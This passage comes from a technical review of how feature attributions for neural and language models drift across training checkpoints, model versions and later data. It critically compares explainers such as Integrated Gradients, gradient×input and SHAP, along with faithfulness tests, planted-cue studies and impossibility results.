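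A useful version of this experiment would compare signed gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and the effect of deleting each token, all for the same output and without special tokens. The analyst would calculate drift with Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and top-k overlap, and save several checkpoints during the first epoch, when much of the change may happen. Half the runs would use the usual declining learning rate and half a constant one, and the analyst would record the distance between parameters each time.

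Ten seeds would give 45 pairs of models for measuring seed-to-seed similarity at every checkpoint, while three seeds give only three. Comparing seeds could reveal differences between models that drift curves alone would miss. For example, if drift in the last epoch is 0.05 but the attributions of two models with different seeds have a similarity of only 0.5, each model has settled, but on different attributions. The words that matter to one model may not matter to the other. Deleting the words on which they disagree would show whether the models use different evidence or the explainer is picking up something else.

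The experiment should also include a change at a known epoch. Using the random-label design of Zhou and colleagues, an analyst could let a model learn one planted word, then replace that word with another in the training data from epoch 4 onward. The drift between epochs 3 and 4 should rise if the model switches to the new word, and deleting each word would confirm whether it had. An explainer whose curve kept falling smoothly through epoch 4 would be a poor choice for deciding when a model's evidence has stabilised.

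## Comparisons across model versions and data from later periods

Attributions can change over time because the model changed or because the texts did. Running two versions of a model on the same inputs isolates changes in the model, while running one model on newer texts isolates changes in the data. Researchers have tried both, but the most detailed comparison of explainers on the same checkpoints uses chest X-rays instead of text.

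### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

In Elangovan and Ting's comparison, the most stable network by overlap was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++.

The top two models swap places partly because of how overlap is averaged across the five diagnoses. The average gives rare diagnoses more weight, so tuberculosis gets 53% of the weight even though it makes up 4% of the test images. The table shows DenseNet201's overlap minus InceptionV3's.

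| Diagnosis | Weight | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | +0.027 | +0.194 |
| Pneumonia | 9% | −0.063 | +0.071 |
| Tuberculosis | 53% | −0.158 | −0.073 |
| COVID-19 | 9% | +0.105 | +0.414 |
| Lung opacity | 6% | −0.072 | −0.034 |

Every gap is more favourable to DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++ than with LayerCAM, so the choice of explainer affects the comparison. But the leading network changes only for pneumonia. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02, an effect that Elangovan and Ting class as negligible.

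They also measured how far the centre of each heatmap moved and how much more concentrated or spread out the heatmap became. These two measures rank the networks in the same order as overlap does, and only correlation gives a different order.

| Measure | LayerCAM, most to least stable | Grad-CAM++, most to least stable |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, displacement and concentration | InceptionV3, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 | DenseNet201, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 |
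| Correlation | ResNet50V2, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 | ResNet50V2, InceptionV3, DenseNet201 |

For ResNet50V2, then, the result depends entirely on the similarity measure and not on the explainer. One possible reason is that overlap here compares the regions where each heatmap exceeds a fifth of its maximum, which in a diffuse heatmap can be most of the image. Two unrelated regions that each cover 87% of the image have an expected overlap of about 0.77. Broad heatmaps would explain how InceptionV3 with LayerCAM can have an overlap of 0.777 but a correlation of only 0.220. The same would happen with text if an analyst selected every token that scored at least a fifth of the maximum.

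Before fine-tuning, InceptionV3 also had a much lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the other two networks. It scored 0.767, against 0.935 for DenseNet201 and 0.911 for ResNet50V2. All three reached at least 0.94 afterwards, so the network whose performance changed most looked the most stable with LayerCAM. Using only images that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning also favours images that were easy from the start.

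Elangovan and Ting call for more than one explainer and answer three objections, one of which is that a single well-chosen explainer is enough. They reply that there is no accepted procedure for matching explainers to networks, and that InceptionV3 looks less stable when the explainer changes. This is a good answer to someone who picked LayerCAM out of habit, but a weaker one to someone who has tested both explainers against the network's behaviour and found that only LayerCAM is faithful, because instability under a poor explainer is no reason to distrust a model.

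Another objection is that changing explanations don't matter if the predictions stay accurate. They reply that clinicians and regulators need explanations they can trust, and that highlighting different regions "signals inconsistency in model reasoning", whether the regions differ between training phases or between explainers. The claim about explainers conflicts with their own thesis. Two explainers applied to one network at one moment explain the same computation, so a difference between the two heatmaps can't be an inconsistency in the network.

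The hardest objection to answer is that explainers measure different things, so disagreement between them is expected and can be informative. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this, and they seem right to argue that it supports their position, since a single explainer then can't establish stability in general. Their advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201, on which explainers agree, is less convincing. Averages of 0.699 and 0.690 can hide disagreement about which images changed, and two explainers may agree because both miss the same change.

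They also imagine a hospital that validates InceptionV3 with LayerCAM and later switches to Grad-CAM++. The measured stability would fall from 0.777 to 0.643 even though the network is the same. Anyone who tracks a language model over several years faces the same risk whenever they change the explainer or settings, and would need to recompute the old attributions.

### Following a language model's mistakes through training

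Tan and colleagues studied Olmo-3-7B-Think with prompts from a benchmark of checkable instructions. A typical prompt is a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. They divided each input into the instruction ("no commas"), the query (the request for an itinerary) and the answer so far. They used AttnLRP to score how much each input token contributed to the first wrong token in the answer, with positive scores for tokens that supported the mistake.

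Eight of the later checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one from training on pairs of better and worse answers, and three from reinforcement learning. The large shift between steps 1,000 and 2,000 came mainly from the query and the answer so far, whose scores became less supportive of the mistake. The scores for these two segments dropped again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The instruction's scores declined more steadily, and the training on pairs of answers lowered the scores for all three segments further. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model became more attentive to the task and relied less on simply continuing its earlier words.

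They note that the scores drop when the logit difference drops. This is weaker support than it may seem, because layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit difference among the tokens. The scores will therefore tend to fall with the logit difference, even though AttnLRP doesn't conserve the total exactly. The informative part is how the fall divides between the segments.

Tan and colleagues divide each input's scores by the largest one, which makes the split among the three segments harder to interpret. Suppose the instruction has a raw score of −1 and a word in the query has the largest score, 4. The instruction's scaled score is then −0.25. If the query word's score later falls to 2, the instruction's scaled score becomes −0.5, although its raw score hasn't changed. A steady decline for the instruction could therefore come partly from changes in the other two segments. Plotting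 the raw scores as well would show whether it does.

The choice of cases creates a further problem, because all of them are mistakes by the checkpoint at step 1,000, with a logit difference above 1. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the logit differences at two checkpoints, with the same mean $\mu$, the same spread and a correlation of $r$ between checkpoints. If they are jointly normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1 > 1] = \mu + r\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_1 > 1] - \mu\big).$$

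If all cases have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 at both checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.7 between checkpoints, the selected cases average 1.9 at the first checkpoint and 0.7 at the second. The model is no better overall. The average falls through regression to the mean, because the analyst picked the cases where the first checkpoint did unusually badly.

If the correlation is 0.7 between any two checkpoints, the curve falls between the first two and is flat afterwards, which would look like an early burst of learning. If distant checkpoints are less alike than neighbouring ones, the curve declines gradually. The drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000 is harder to explain by selection, so it is better evidence of a real change. Olmo presumably did learn to follow instructions during this training, so selection probably exaggerates the early shift rather than creating it.

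Starting the curve at step 2,000 would remove much of the bias. One could also collect mistakes by the final checkpoint and follow them backwards. If those cases also look better at the neighbouring checkpoint, selection is having an effect. Tan and colleagues make a somewhat cleaner comparison elsewhere in the same paper. They selected mistakes by a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and then ran models with 1.7 and 4 billion on them. The scores were more negative for the 4-billion model than for the 1.7-billion one, although the mistakes came from neither. The selection still depended partly on the larger models. When the smallest model's top predictions included no suitable alternative to the wrong token, they looked for one in the predictions of a stronger model, such as the 1.7-billion one, and they dropped cases without a valid alternative.

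Using fixed inputs has a drawback when a model wrote part of the input. The answer so far comes from the checkpoint at step 1,000, so later checkpoints have to continue text they might never have written. Their scores for that segment reflect how they handle an earlier model's draft, which may differ from how they handle their own.

### A reliability score that penalises change

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* turns drift into a score between 0 and 1. For an input $x$ and the attributions $E_t(x)$ and $E_{t+\Delta}(x)$ from two checkpoints, the model-evolution score is

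$$\text{ERI-M}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + d\big(E_t(x), E_{t+\Delta}(x)\big)},$$

where $d$ is a distance. No drift gives a score of 1 and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The underlying assumption is that explanations should evolve smoothly, so a small change to a model should change its explanations only a little. The formal version of this axiom says less than that. It requires the score to approach 1 as drift approaches 0, which is a property of the formula and holds for every explainer.

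Smoothness is a reasonable requirement when the model's use of its inputs has barely changed, but the definition limits only the distance between the parameters. If a model switches from one cue to another between checkpoints, a faithful explainer should show high drift and would therefore get a low reliability score. An explainer that always returns the same numbers would get a perfect score. The paper acknowledges this and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

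If the distance measure depends on the size of the attributions, the result also depends on their units. For example, a drift of 0.9 gives a reliability score of 0.53. Dividing every attribution by ten reduces the drift to 0.09 and raises the reliability score to 0.92, although the relative sizes of the attributions stay the same.

The paper reports the following drift between checkpoints on three kinds of data, none of them text.

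| Explainer | Brain signals | Smartphone motion | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Permutation importance | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random scores drift less than all four established explainers on two of the three datasets. If the figures are distances, as they are supposed to be, the measure can't separate reliable explanations from noise, the purpose stated in the paper's title. But the table includes a drift of −0.29, which is impossible for a distance and would give a reliability score of 1.4 on a scale that ends at 1. Some entries may be correlations, in which case higher figures would indicate more stability. Either way, the table is a poor basis for ranking explainers.

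MCIR is the research group's own explainer, and according to a note to the table, its drift is zero by construction. Its first place therefore follows from its design rather than from the experiment. If its scores really stay the same at every checkpoint, it also can't show when a model has started to use different features.

The paper tested whether the choice of distance matters by comparing Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance. The rankings of the explainers under different distances had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.92. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the three is used, but all three depend on the sizes of the scores, and a rank correlation or top-k overlap might have given different results. In a test on simulated electricity data, the checkpoint with the most reliable explanations was also the one with the lowest loss, so choosing by the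 reliability score did no harm there, but the test doesn't show that it helped.

### Comparing attribution changes with output changes

A change in attributions is more believable if the model's outputs changed as well. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, test this for pairs of model versions A and B. Their explainer replaces one feature at a time with a typical value from the training data and records how much the score of a class falls. They always use the class that version B predicts. If $\Delta\phi_j$ is the change in feature $j$'s attribution and $\Delta f$ the change in the model's output, their two main checks are

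$$\text{DCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big|\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x)\Big|, \qquad \text{BAC} = \operatorname{corr}_x\Big(\sum_j |\Delta\phi_j(x)|,\; |\Delta f(x)|\Big).$$

The conservation error (DCE) measures whether the attribution changes add up to the output change. The behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC) measures whether attributions change most on the inputs where the output changes most.

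Hemmat and Fatemi applied the checks to 45 pairs of classical models on two medical and chemical datasets and one of handwritten digits. Changing the kernel of a support vector machine, which determines what shapes of boundary the classifier can draw between classes, gave a coupling of 0.998 on breast-cancer data. Changes that should make no difference, such as using a different algorithm to find nearest neighbours, left the ten most important features the same and gave a conservation error of zero. An analyst of language models could copy that control by recomputing attributions after a change that can't affect the outputs.

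The average coupling was 0.81 for random forests but 0.17 for gradient boosting. A low value has more than one possible cause. Suppose version A computes $2x_1$, version B computes $2x_2$, and both features equal 1. The output is 2 both times, but the attributions change from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$. Version B relies on a different feature but gives the same answer, so comparing accuracy can't reveal the change. Hemmat and Fatemi sensibly flag large attribution changes with low coupling as risky and recommend investigating them.

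However, neither check tests whether an explainer assigns the changes to the right features. DCE depends on the sum of the changes and BAC on the sum of their sizes. Shuffling the changes among the features of each input would leave both figures the same, so an explainer could assign them to the wrong words throughout and still pass both checks.

The conservation error also includes something that isn't an error. For a linear model, the attributions of an input add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the typical input used for replacement. The difference inside the DCE formula is then

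$$\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x) = -\Delta f(b).$$

Perfect attributions therefore fail the check whenever the two versions give different outputs for $b$. The same equation holds for Integrated Gradients with $b$ as the reference input. Switching to that method, as Hemmat and Fatemi suggest when DCE is high, therefore doesn't solve the problem, but comparing the attribution changes with the change in $f(x) - f(b)$ would solve it.

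The choice of output probably affected their results too. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models had the largest average attribution changes, 36 and 19, compared with 2 to 9 for the other families. The output for these two is the log-odds of the class. When all five nearest neighbours agree, the probability is 1 and the log-odds would be infinite, so a tiny constant caps them at about 20.7. If one neighbour disagrees, the log-odds are 1.4, so a single vote can move the output by 19. Going from five neighbours to ten makes unanimous votes less common, and it produced the largest attribution change on the digits data. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the models changed their use of the features.

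### The same model on later texts

Drift as defined so far cannot be measured on data from a later period, because there is no earlier attribution of the same text to compare with. Researchers can still test whether attributions remain faithful. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on six datasets of news, fact-checks and reviews, then tested eight explainers on texts from the training period and two later periods. For restaurant reviews, the training period ended in 2018 and the later periods were 2019–2020 and 2021 to January 2022.

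Zhao and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the top tokens are removed. Sufficiency is high when the probability falls little with only the top tokens kept. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the top tokens and 0.8 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is $1 - (0.9 - 0.8) = 0.9$, before adjusting for the model's output on an empty text. They averaged over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and divided by the result for randomly chosen tokens, so a value below 1 is worse than chance.

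They expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. On the three datasets where accuracy declined steadily, sufficiency declined with it only for gradient×input on news, and for attention and scaled attention (attention multiplied by its gradient) on the two sets of product reviews. The other explainers showed no pattern, and overall the direction of change depended on the explainer. Someone who tested only gradient×input on the news texts would have concluded that explanations become less faithful over time.

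Explainers often differed widely. Scaled attention scored above 2.16 on restaurant reviews in every period and on both tests, and it was the best explainer in most settings. LIME and GradientSHAP did no better than random tokens. If an explainer is no better than chance in the training period, its faithfulness cannot fall much further, so its apparent stability over time is weak evidence in its favor.

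Dividing an explainer's score by the score for random tokens makes datasets easier to compare, but it can also create a trend. If an explainer's comprehensiveness is 0.30 in both periods while the random score rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5. This might happen because later texts are shorter or leave the model less certain. Reporting both scores would reveal such cases.

The ranking of explainers also depended on the faithfulness test. Zhao and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the top 20% of tokens from each text and checked how well it reproduced the first model's predictions. DeepLIFT did better than gradient×input on this test, although it had done worse on sufficiency. On later restaurant reviews, the match was about 80% with DeepLIFT's tokens and 55% with gradient×input's. They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy test, even on data from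 the training period.

The two tests might also measure different things. The sufficiency test runs the original model on fragments of text unlike anything in its training data, so the model's output may be erratic. The second classifier learns from such fragments, but it can use clues that the original model did not use. Good results with DeepLIFT's tokens show that the tokens contain information about the prediction, but not that the original model relied on them. Neither test alone can establish which explainer is more faithful.

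Zhao and colleagues also looked at which words scaled attention picked out. In the fact-checking data, "web", "site" and "published" were prominent at first, and "video", "social" and "post" later. Since the model was the same throughout, these changes can't show that it learned anything new. They come from the texts, and possibly only from how often each word occurs:

$$P(\text{word is among the top tokens}) = P(\text{word occurs}) \times P(\text{it is among the top tokens} \mid \text{it occurs}).$$

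If "video" occurs in 5% of the earlier texts and 20% of the later ones, and in both periods the explainer selects it in half the texts that contain it, it becomes four times as common among the top tokens. An analyst interested in how the model treats the word should instead compare how often the explainer selects it when it occurs.

Another way to compare periods without matching inputs is to average the attributions within each period, as *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* does for its score of robustness to shifting data. These averages are meaningful only if each feature means the same thing in every input. That is true of columns in a table but not of token positions, since the fifth token of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another. For text, the analyst would have to average by word or by part of the prompt.

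### Fraud detection under data drift

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied a model on tabular data whose inputs changed over time while the link between inputs and labels stayed about the same. The model was an isolation forest, which detects unusual card transactions by splitting the data at random and finding those that end up alone after few splits. Its explainer, ExIFFI, assigns importance to the features used in those splits. The earliest 60% of transactions formed the training period, and the rest made up four later periods of 59,054 each.

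Between 54 and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later periods. Two tests found no sign that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed, though they may have missed a change. The original model's attributions became slightly less concentrated, with the five most important features receiving 18% of the total in the first later period and 17% in the fourth. Meanwhile the model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so the concentration of attributions gave little indication that detection was getting worse.

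Isolation forests depend on random splits, so a fall from 18% to 17% may be due to chance. Training a second forest on the same data would show how much the figure varies. Concentration also doesn't measure which features rank highest, so five other features with the same combined share would give the same figure.

Ozechi therefore also tested fidelity by replacing the five most important features with their medians from the training period and measuring how much the anomaly score changed. Explanations made for an old model still identified features that affected a retrained model's score, but explanations made for the retrained model did consistently better. The gap stayed about the same from period to period instead of growing with drift. This suggests that replacing the model reduced the old explanations' accuracy more than the age of the data did.

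### When the model and the data both change

Companies often retrain a model on new data and then use it on new data, so the model and the data change at the same time. Ozechi ran both the original and retrained models on data from every period, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The invented figures below separate them for the average share of attribution that "video" receives in texts where it occurs.

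| | Earlier texts | Later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| New model | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Comparing the old model on earlier texts with the new model on later texts gives an increase of 0.15. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 0.02 of the increase and the texts for 0.13. In the opposite order, the texts account for 0.06 and the model for 0.09. The split depends on the order because the two models' attributions for "video" differ mainly in the new kind of text. A single figure for "the effect of retraining" would hide this, so it is better to report the results for all four combinations of model and texts. This requires the old model and the old texts, which are easy to save in advance but often can't be recovered later.

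### Which results rest on more than one explainer or measure

| Study | Data | Explainers compared over time | Measures or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elangovan and Ting | Chest X-rays | Two, closely related | Four, with conflicting rankings |
| Tan and colleagues | Text | One | Scores by segment |
| *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* | Signals, electricity load, photographs | Several | Three distances, with similar rankings |
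| Hemmat and Fatemi | Tables, handwritten digits | One | Several |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text | Eight | Two tests and a second classifier, with conflicting results |
| Ozechi | Card transactions | One | Concentration and a replacement test |

Tan and colleagues compared three explainers on 60 mistakes, but only at one point in training, so it is unknown whether the other two explainers would show the same shifts in Olmo. They also tried other correct alternatives to the wrong token in 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the mistake stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of alternative has a limited effect at a single checkpoint. No text study in the table compares explainers over time on a changing model. One compares them over time but keeps the model fixed, and another follows a changing model with a single explainer.

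## What an attribution can establish about model reasoning

A change in attribution scores is evidence about a model only if the scores reflect what its output depends on. Analysts can check this by planting a cue in the input, because they then know at least one token that should affect the output.

### Planted cues in classifiers

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar put a marker token at the start of 80% of the training examples, with a different marker for each label. The validation examples had no markers. At every epoch, Dhayalkar computed the marker's average share of the attribution on 200 marked training examples. The share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high, and Dhayalkar concluded that attributions can show reliance on a shortcut that accuracy does not reveal.

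Dhayalkar never removed or swapped the marker, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the output depended on it. If the share tracks dependence, the models relied on the marker less after the peak. But gradient×input can also fall while a token's effect grows, as it did in the tanh example, so the models may have relied on the marker increasingly. Swapping the two markers on the same 200 examples at every epoch would have shown whether that dependence rose or fell. Removing the marker would also have been a fair test, because a fifth of the training examples had no marker.

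The accuracy figures contain some indirect evidence. Peak accuracy on clean validation data was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in the runs without markers, which suggests that the models trained with markers had learned less from the rest of the text. But a developer who doesn't know about a cue has no run without it to compare with.

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues used planted cues to compare explainers, and they checked that their models used the cues. They inserted markers into copies of real examples and set the labels by the marker alone. On a test set made only of such examples, models trained with the cue were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without it were right 50% of the time. Since the surrounding text didn't help predict these labels, the models trained with the cue must have used it.

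The experiment used a single marker and two kinds of two-token cue. In one of the two-token cues, the marker determines the label only if another special token occurs in the same text. The table gives the average percentage of cue tokens that each explainer ranked in the top one or top two, depending on the cue.

| Explainer | LSTM, one marker, short reviews | BERT, one marker, short reviews | LSTM, marker in context, long reviews | BERT, marker in context, long reviews |
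|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 95 | 99 | 50 | 87 |
| Gradient×input | 100 | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| LIME | 100 | 98 | 66 | 77 |

Gradient×input identifies a single marker perfectly on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. Even on the LSTM, it finds only about a third of the cue tokens when the cue depends on context. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 100 to 29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

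This matters for Dhayalkar's result because DistilBERT and MiniLM are closely related to BERT. The 29% figure may not apply there, however, because Bastings and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, while Dhayalkar used absolute values. A marker with a large negative score would rank last for Bastings and colleagues but first for Dhayalkar.

A planted cue also tests very little of the attribution. As Jukić and colleagues point out, it gives the true importance of the inserted tokens and no information about the rest of the input. For drift, the rest is most of what counts. Suppose an explainer always ranks the marker first and orders the other tokens at random. It passes the single-marker test perfectly. Yet for a sentence of $n$ tokens and a model that hasn't changed, its expected Spearman drift is

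$$\frac{n-2}{n+1},$$

which is 0.86 for 20 tokens.

### Cues in prompts

For generative models, the cue can be an example in the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which all examples but one fit two rules. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. Only an example such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families on such tasks. For the questions that the models answered correctly, they checked whether each explainer gave the decisive example the highest total score.

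The gradient norm was usually the best gradient-based explainer, and Integrated Gradients was the worst on all six tasks. Gradient-based explainers also tended to do worse on larger models, so an explainer validated on a small model may not work as well on a large one.

Removing each example in turn worked best overall, but on some tasks it found the decisive example only about half the time. Ye and colleagues traced this to default rules. When they left out the decisive example in one task, Gemma-2-2B was right 98% of the time if the correct rule was its favourite and 0.5% of the time if it was the other. Removing the example therefore can't change the answer in about half of the questions. If removal picks among ten examples at random in those cases and is always right in the others, it should succeed 55% of the time, and the actual figure was 56%. (Defaults can't be the whole story, because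 in another task the model's preference was much weaker and removal still succeeded only 51% of the time.)

Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of the removal method, but it seems at least as reasonable to count them as errors in the answer key. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, its answer didn't depend on the example, even if the model processed it while producing the answer.

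Rankings of explainers also vary between generative models on other tests. *Noiser* (2025) scored the faithfulness of several explainers, including SHAP, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. Of these three, SHAP scored best on two Qwen2 models, and gradient×input scored best on two Llama models and the smaller of two Gemma models. Integrated Gradients narrowly led on the larger Gemma model.

### Removing tokens

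Most texts contain no planted cue, so researchers usually test faithfulness by removing or adding tokens. A deletion test removes them from the highest score down and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds tokens in the same order. If the scores are faithful, the output should change faster than with a random order.

Nguyen ran deletion and insertion tests on the Integrated Gradients scores for OLMoE. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The completeness error is large on this model, but its size correlated only weakly with success (−0.26 under deletion and −0.22 under insertion). Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic of Integrated Gradients but a poor guide to the quality of the ranking.

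Removing a token produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Without "hate", "I hate the movie" becomes "I the movie", or the same words with a blank in the gap. If the output falls, the model may have relied on "hate", or it may just handle broken sentences badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accounts for this problem by defining an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking single tokens. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked text.

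On this definition, calling an attribution "faithful" is incomplete until the analyst names the intervention. This helps comparisons over time because the analyst must then apply the same intervention at every checkpoint. However, inputs with blanks may still be less familiar to some checkpoints than to others. Replacing "hate" with a natural word such as "watched" avoids the blank but adds the effect of the new word.

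Another solution, used in a test called ROAR, is to remove the top-ranked tokens from the training data and train again, so that the new model is familiar with such text. But if a review contains both "awful" and "boring", a model retrained without "awful" can learn to use "boring" instead, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the original model relied on "awful". Jukić and colleagues note that a later version, Recursive ROAR, reduces this problem but requires many more rounds of training. Both versions measure what a new model can learn, so they don't quite show an analyst what two existing checkpoints rely on.

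After removing part of a generative model's prompt, an analyst can let the model write a new answer or recompute the probability of the original one. Nguyen recommends recomputing the probability, because a new answer responds to a different question. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead compares new answers with the original and finds that removal has a limited effect under every explainer, because models can produce plausible text from memory. As with the default rules, a small effect may mean that the model had another way to reach the same answer.

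Some tests randomly keep or remove each token, with the probability of keeping it equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this favors explainers that give high scores. If one explainer's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, the test keeps about 16 of 20 tokens for the first and 6 for the second. The model's output will probably change less with 16 tokens, even if both explainers rank the tokens identically. The paper rescales the scores so that the test keeps the same expected amount of text for every explainer. Without this rescaling, a model could appear to become easier to explain during training only because its scores grew.

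### When faithfulness tests disagree

Different tests can give opposite results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote in words. On a set of commonsense questions, the tests disagreed in 48% of cases on average across four models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict for token scores when sufficiency and their second classifier ranked DeepLIFT and gradient×input in opposite orders.

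Tests can rank explainers differently, partly because of how the tests work. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found on images that tests that alter pixels step by step tend to give similar rankings to one another, as do tests that correlate attribution scores with the model's output. It attributes much of the disagreement between tests to an explainer whose mechanism matched that of one test. Running three similar tests therefore provides little more evidence than running one.

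*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more basic reason. One criterion may require the model's internal computation to run through the tokens in the explanation, while another requires the output to fall when those tokens are removed. These are separate claims about the model, and the decisive example in Ye and colleagues' prompts could satisfy the first and fail the second. The paper argues that scores don't determine which claim is being made, so the analyst has to choose one based on what the explanation is for. This seems right, and it means that a failed test refutes an attribution only if the attribution was meant to support the claim being tested.

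### The impossibility theorem

Even an analyst with a precise question may be unable to answer it from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature changes by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed.

The theorem covers explainers that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

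The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference gives some weight to values outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet this last condition.

We can see why the scores fail in a model with one feature. Let the feature's value be 1 and its reference value be 0, and suppose $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. But $f$ may be rising, falling or flat at 1, so we can't infer from the score how a small change in the feature would affect the output. We can also get any score by changing $f(0)$ while keeping $f$ the same near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every local behaviour and every score, there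 is a model with both.

Now suppose a user tries to tell two local behaviours apart from the scores, for example whether the output ignores a feature or reacts to it. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. In the worst case over all models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

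A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, does just as well.

Trained networks may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no better on images. None of the data was text, so it is still unclear how large the problem is for language models.

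Some narrower tasks escape the theorem. For a linear model, the usual explainers recover the behaviour exactly. The effect of a sufficiently small change can be read from the gradient, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP can still get it wrong. And anyone who can run the model can simply try changes. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

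$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give 92%. The cost grows quickly when features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features.

Gradient×input isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover Dhayalkar's scores. It also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where Nguyen found that completeness fails. But that doesn't make either explainer reliable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves a related result for gradients on tabular data, and many of its negative results extend to anything calculated from gradients. If a model's gradient can change arbitrarily fast, knowing it at one input doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. Limiting how fast the gradient can change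 helps, but explaining a larger finite number of inputs doesn't.

For text, the usual question is what happens if a token disappears. A token that is either present or blank has only two values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend only to features with more than a few. If the model responds to a single token, completeness even makes the score equal to the effect of deletion. But tokens interact. In these three small models, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is blank:

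| Model | Integrated Gradients scores | Effect of deleting one token |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both tokens: $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds them up: $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs either token: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

SHAP with the same reference gives the same scores. A model could change from needing both tokens to needing only one, whichever it is, and neither explainer would show drift. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar limit for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

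### Four claims and their evidence

Papers on attributions over time often move from statements about scores to statements about reasoning within a sentence or two, so it helps to separate four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The scores changed under this explainer and measure | Scores for the same inputs, with the same settings, at both checkpoints |
| The scores changed under several explainers and measures | The same comparison with explainers that are unlikely to share mistakes |
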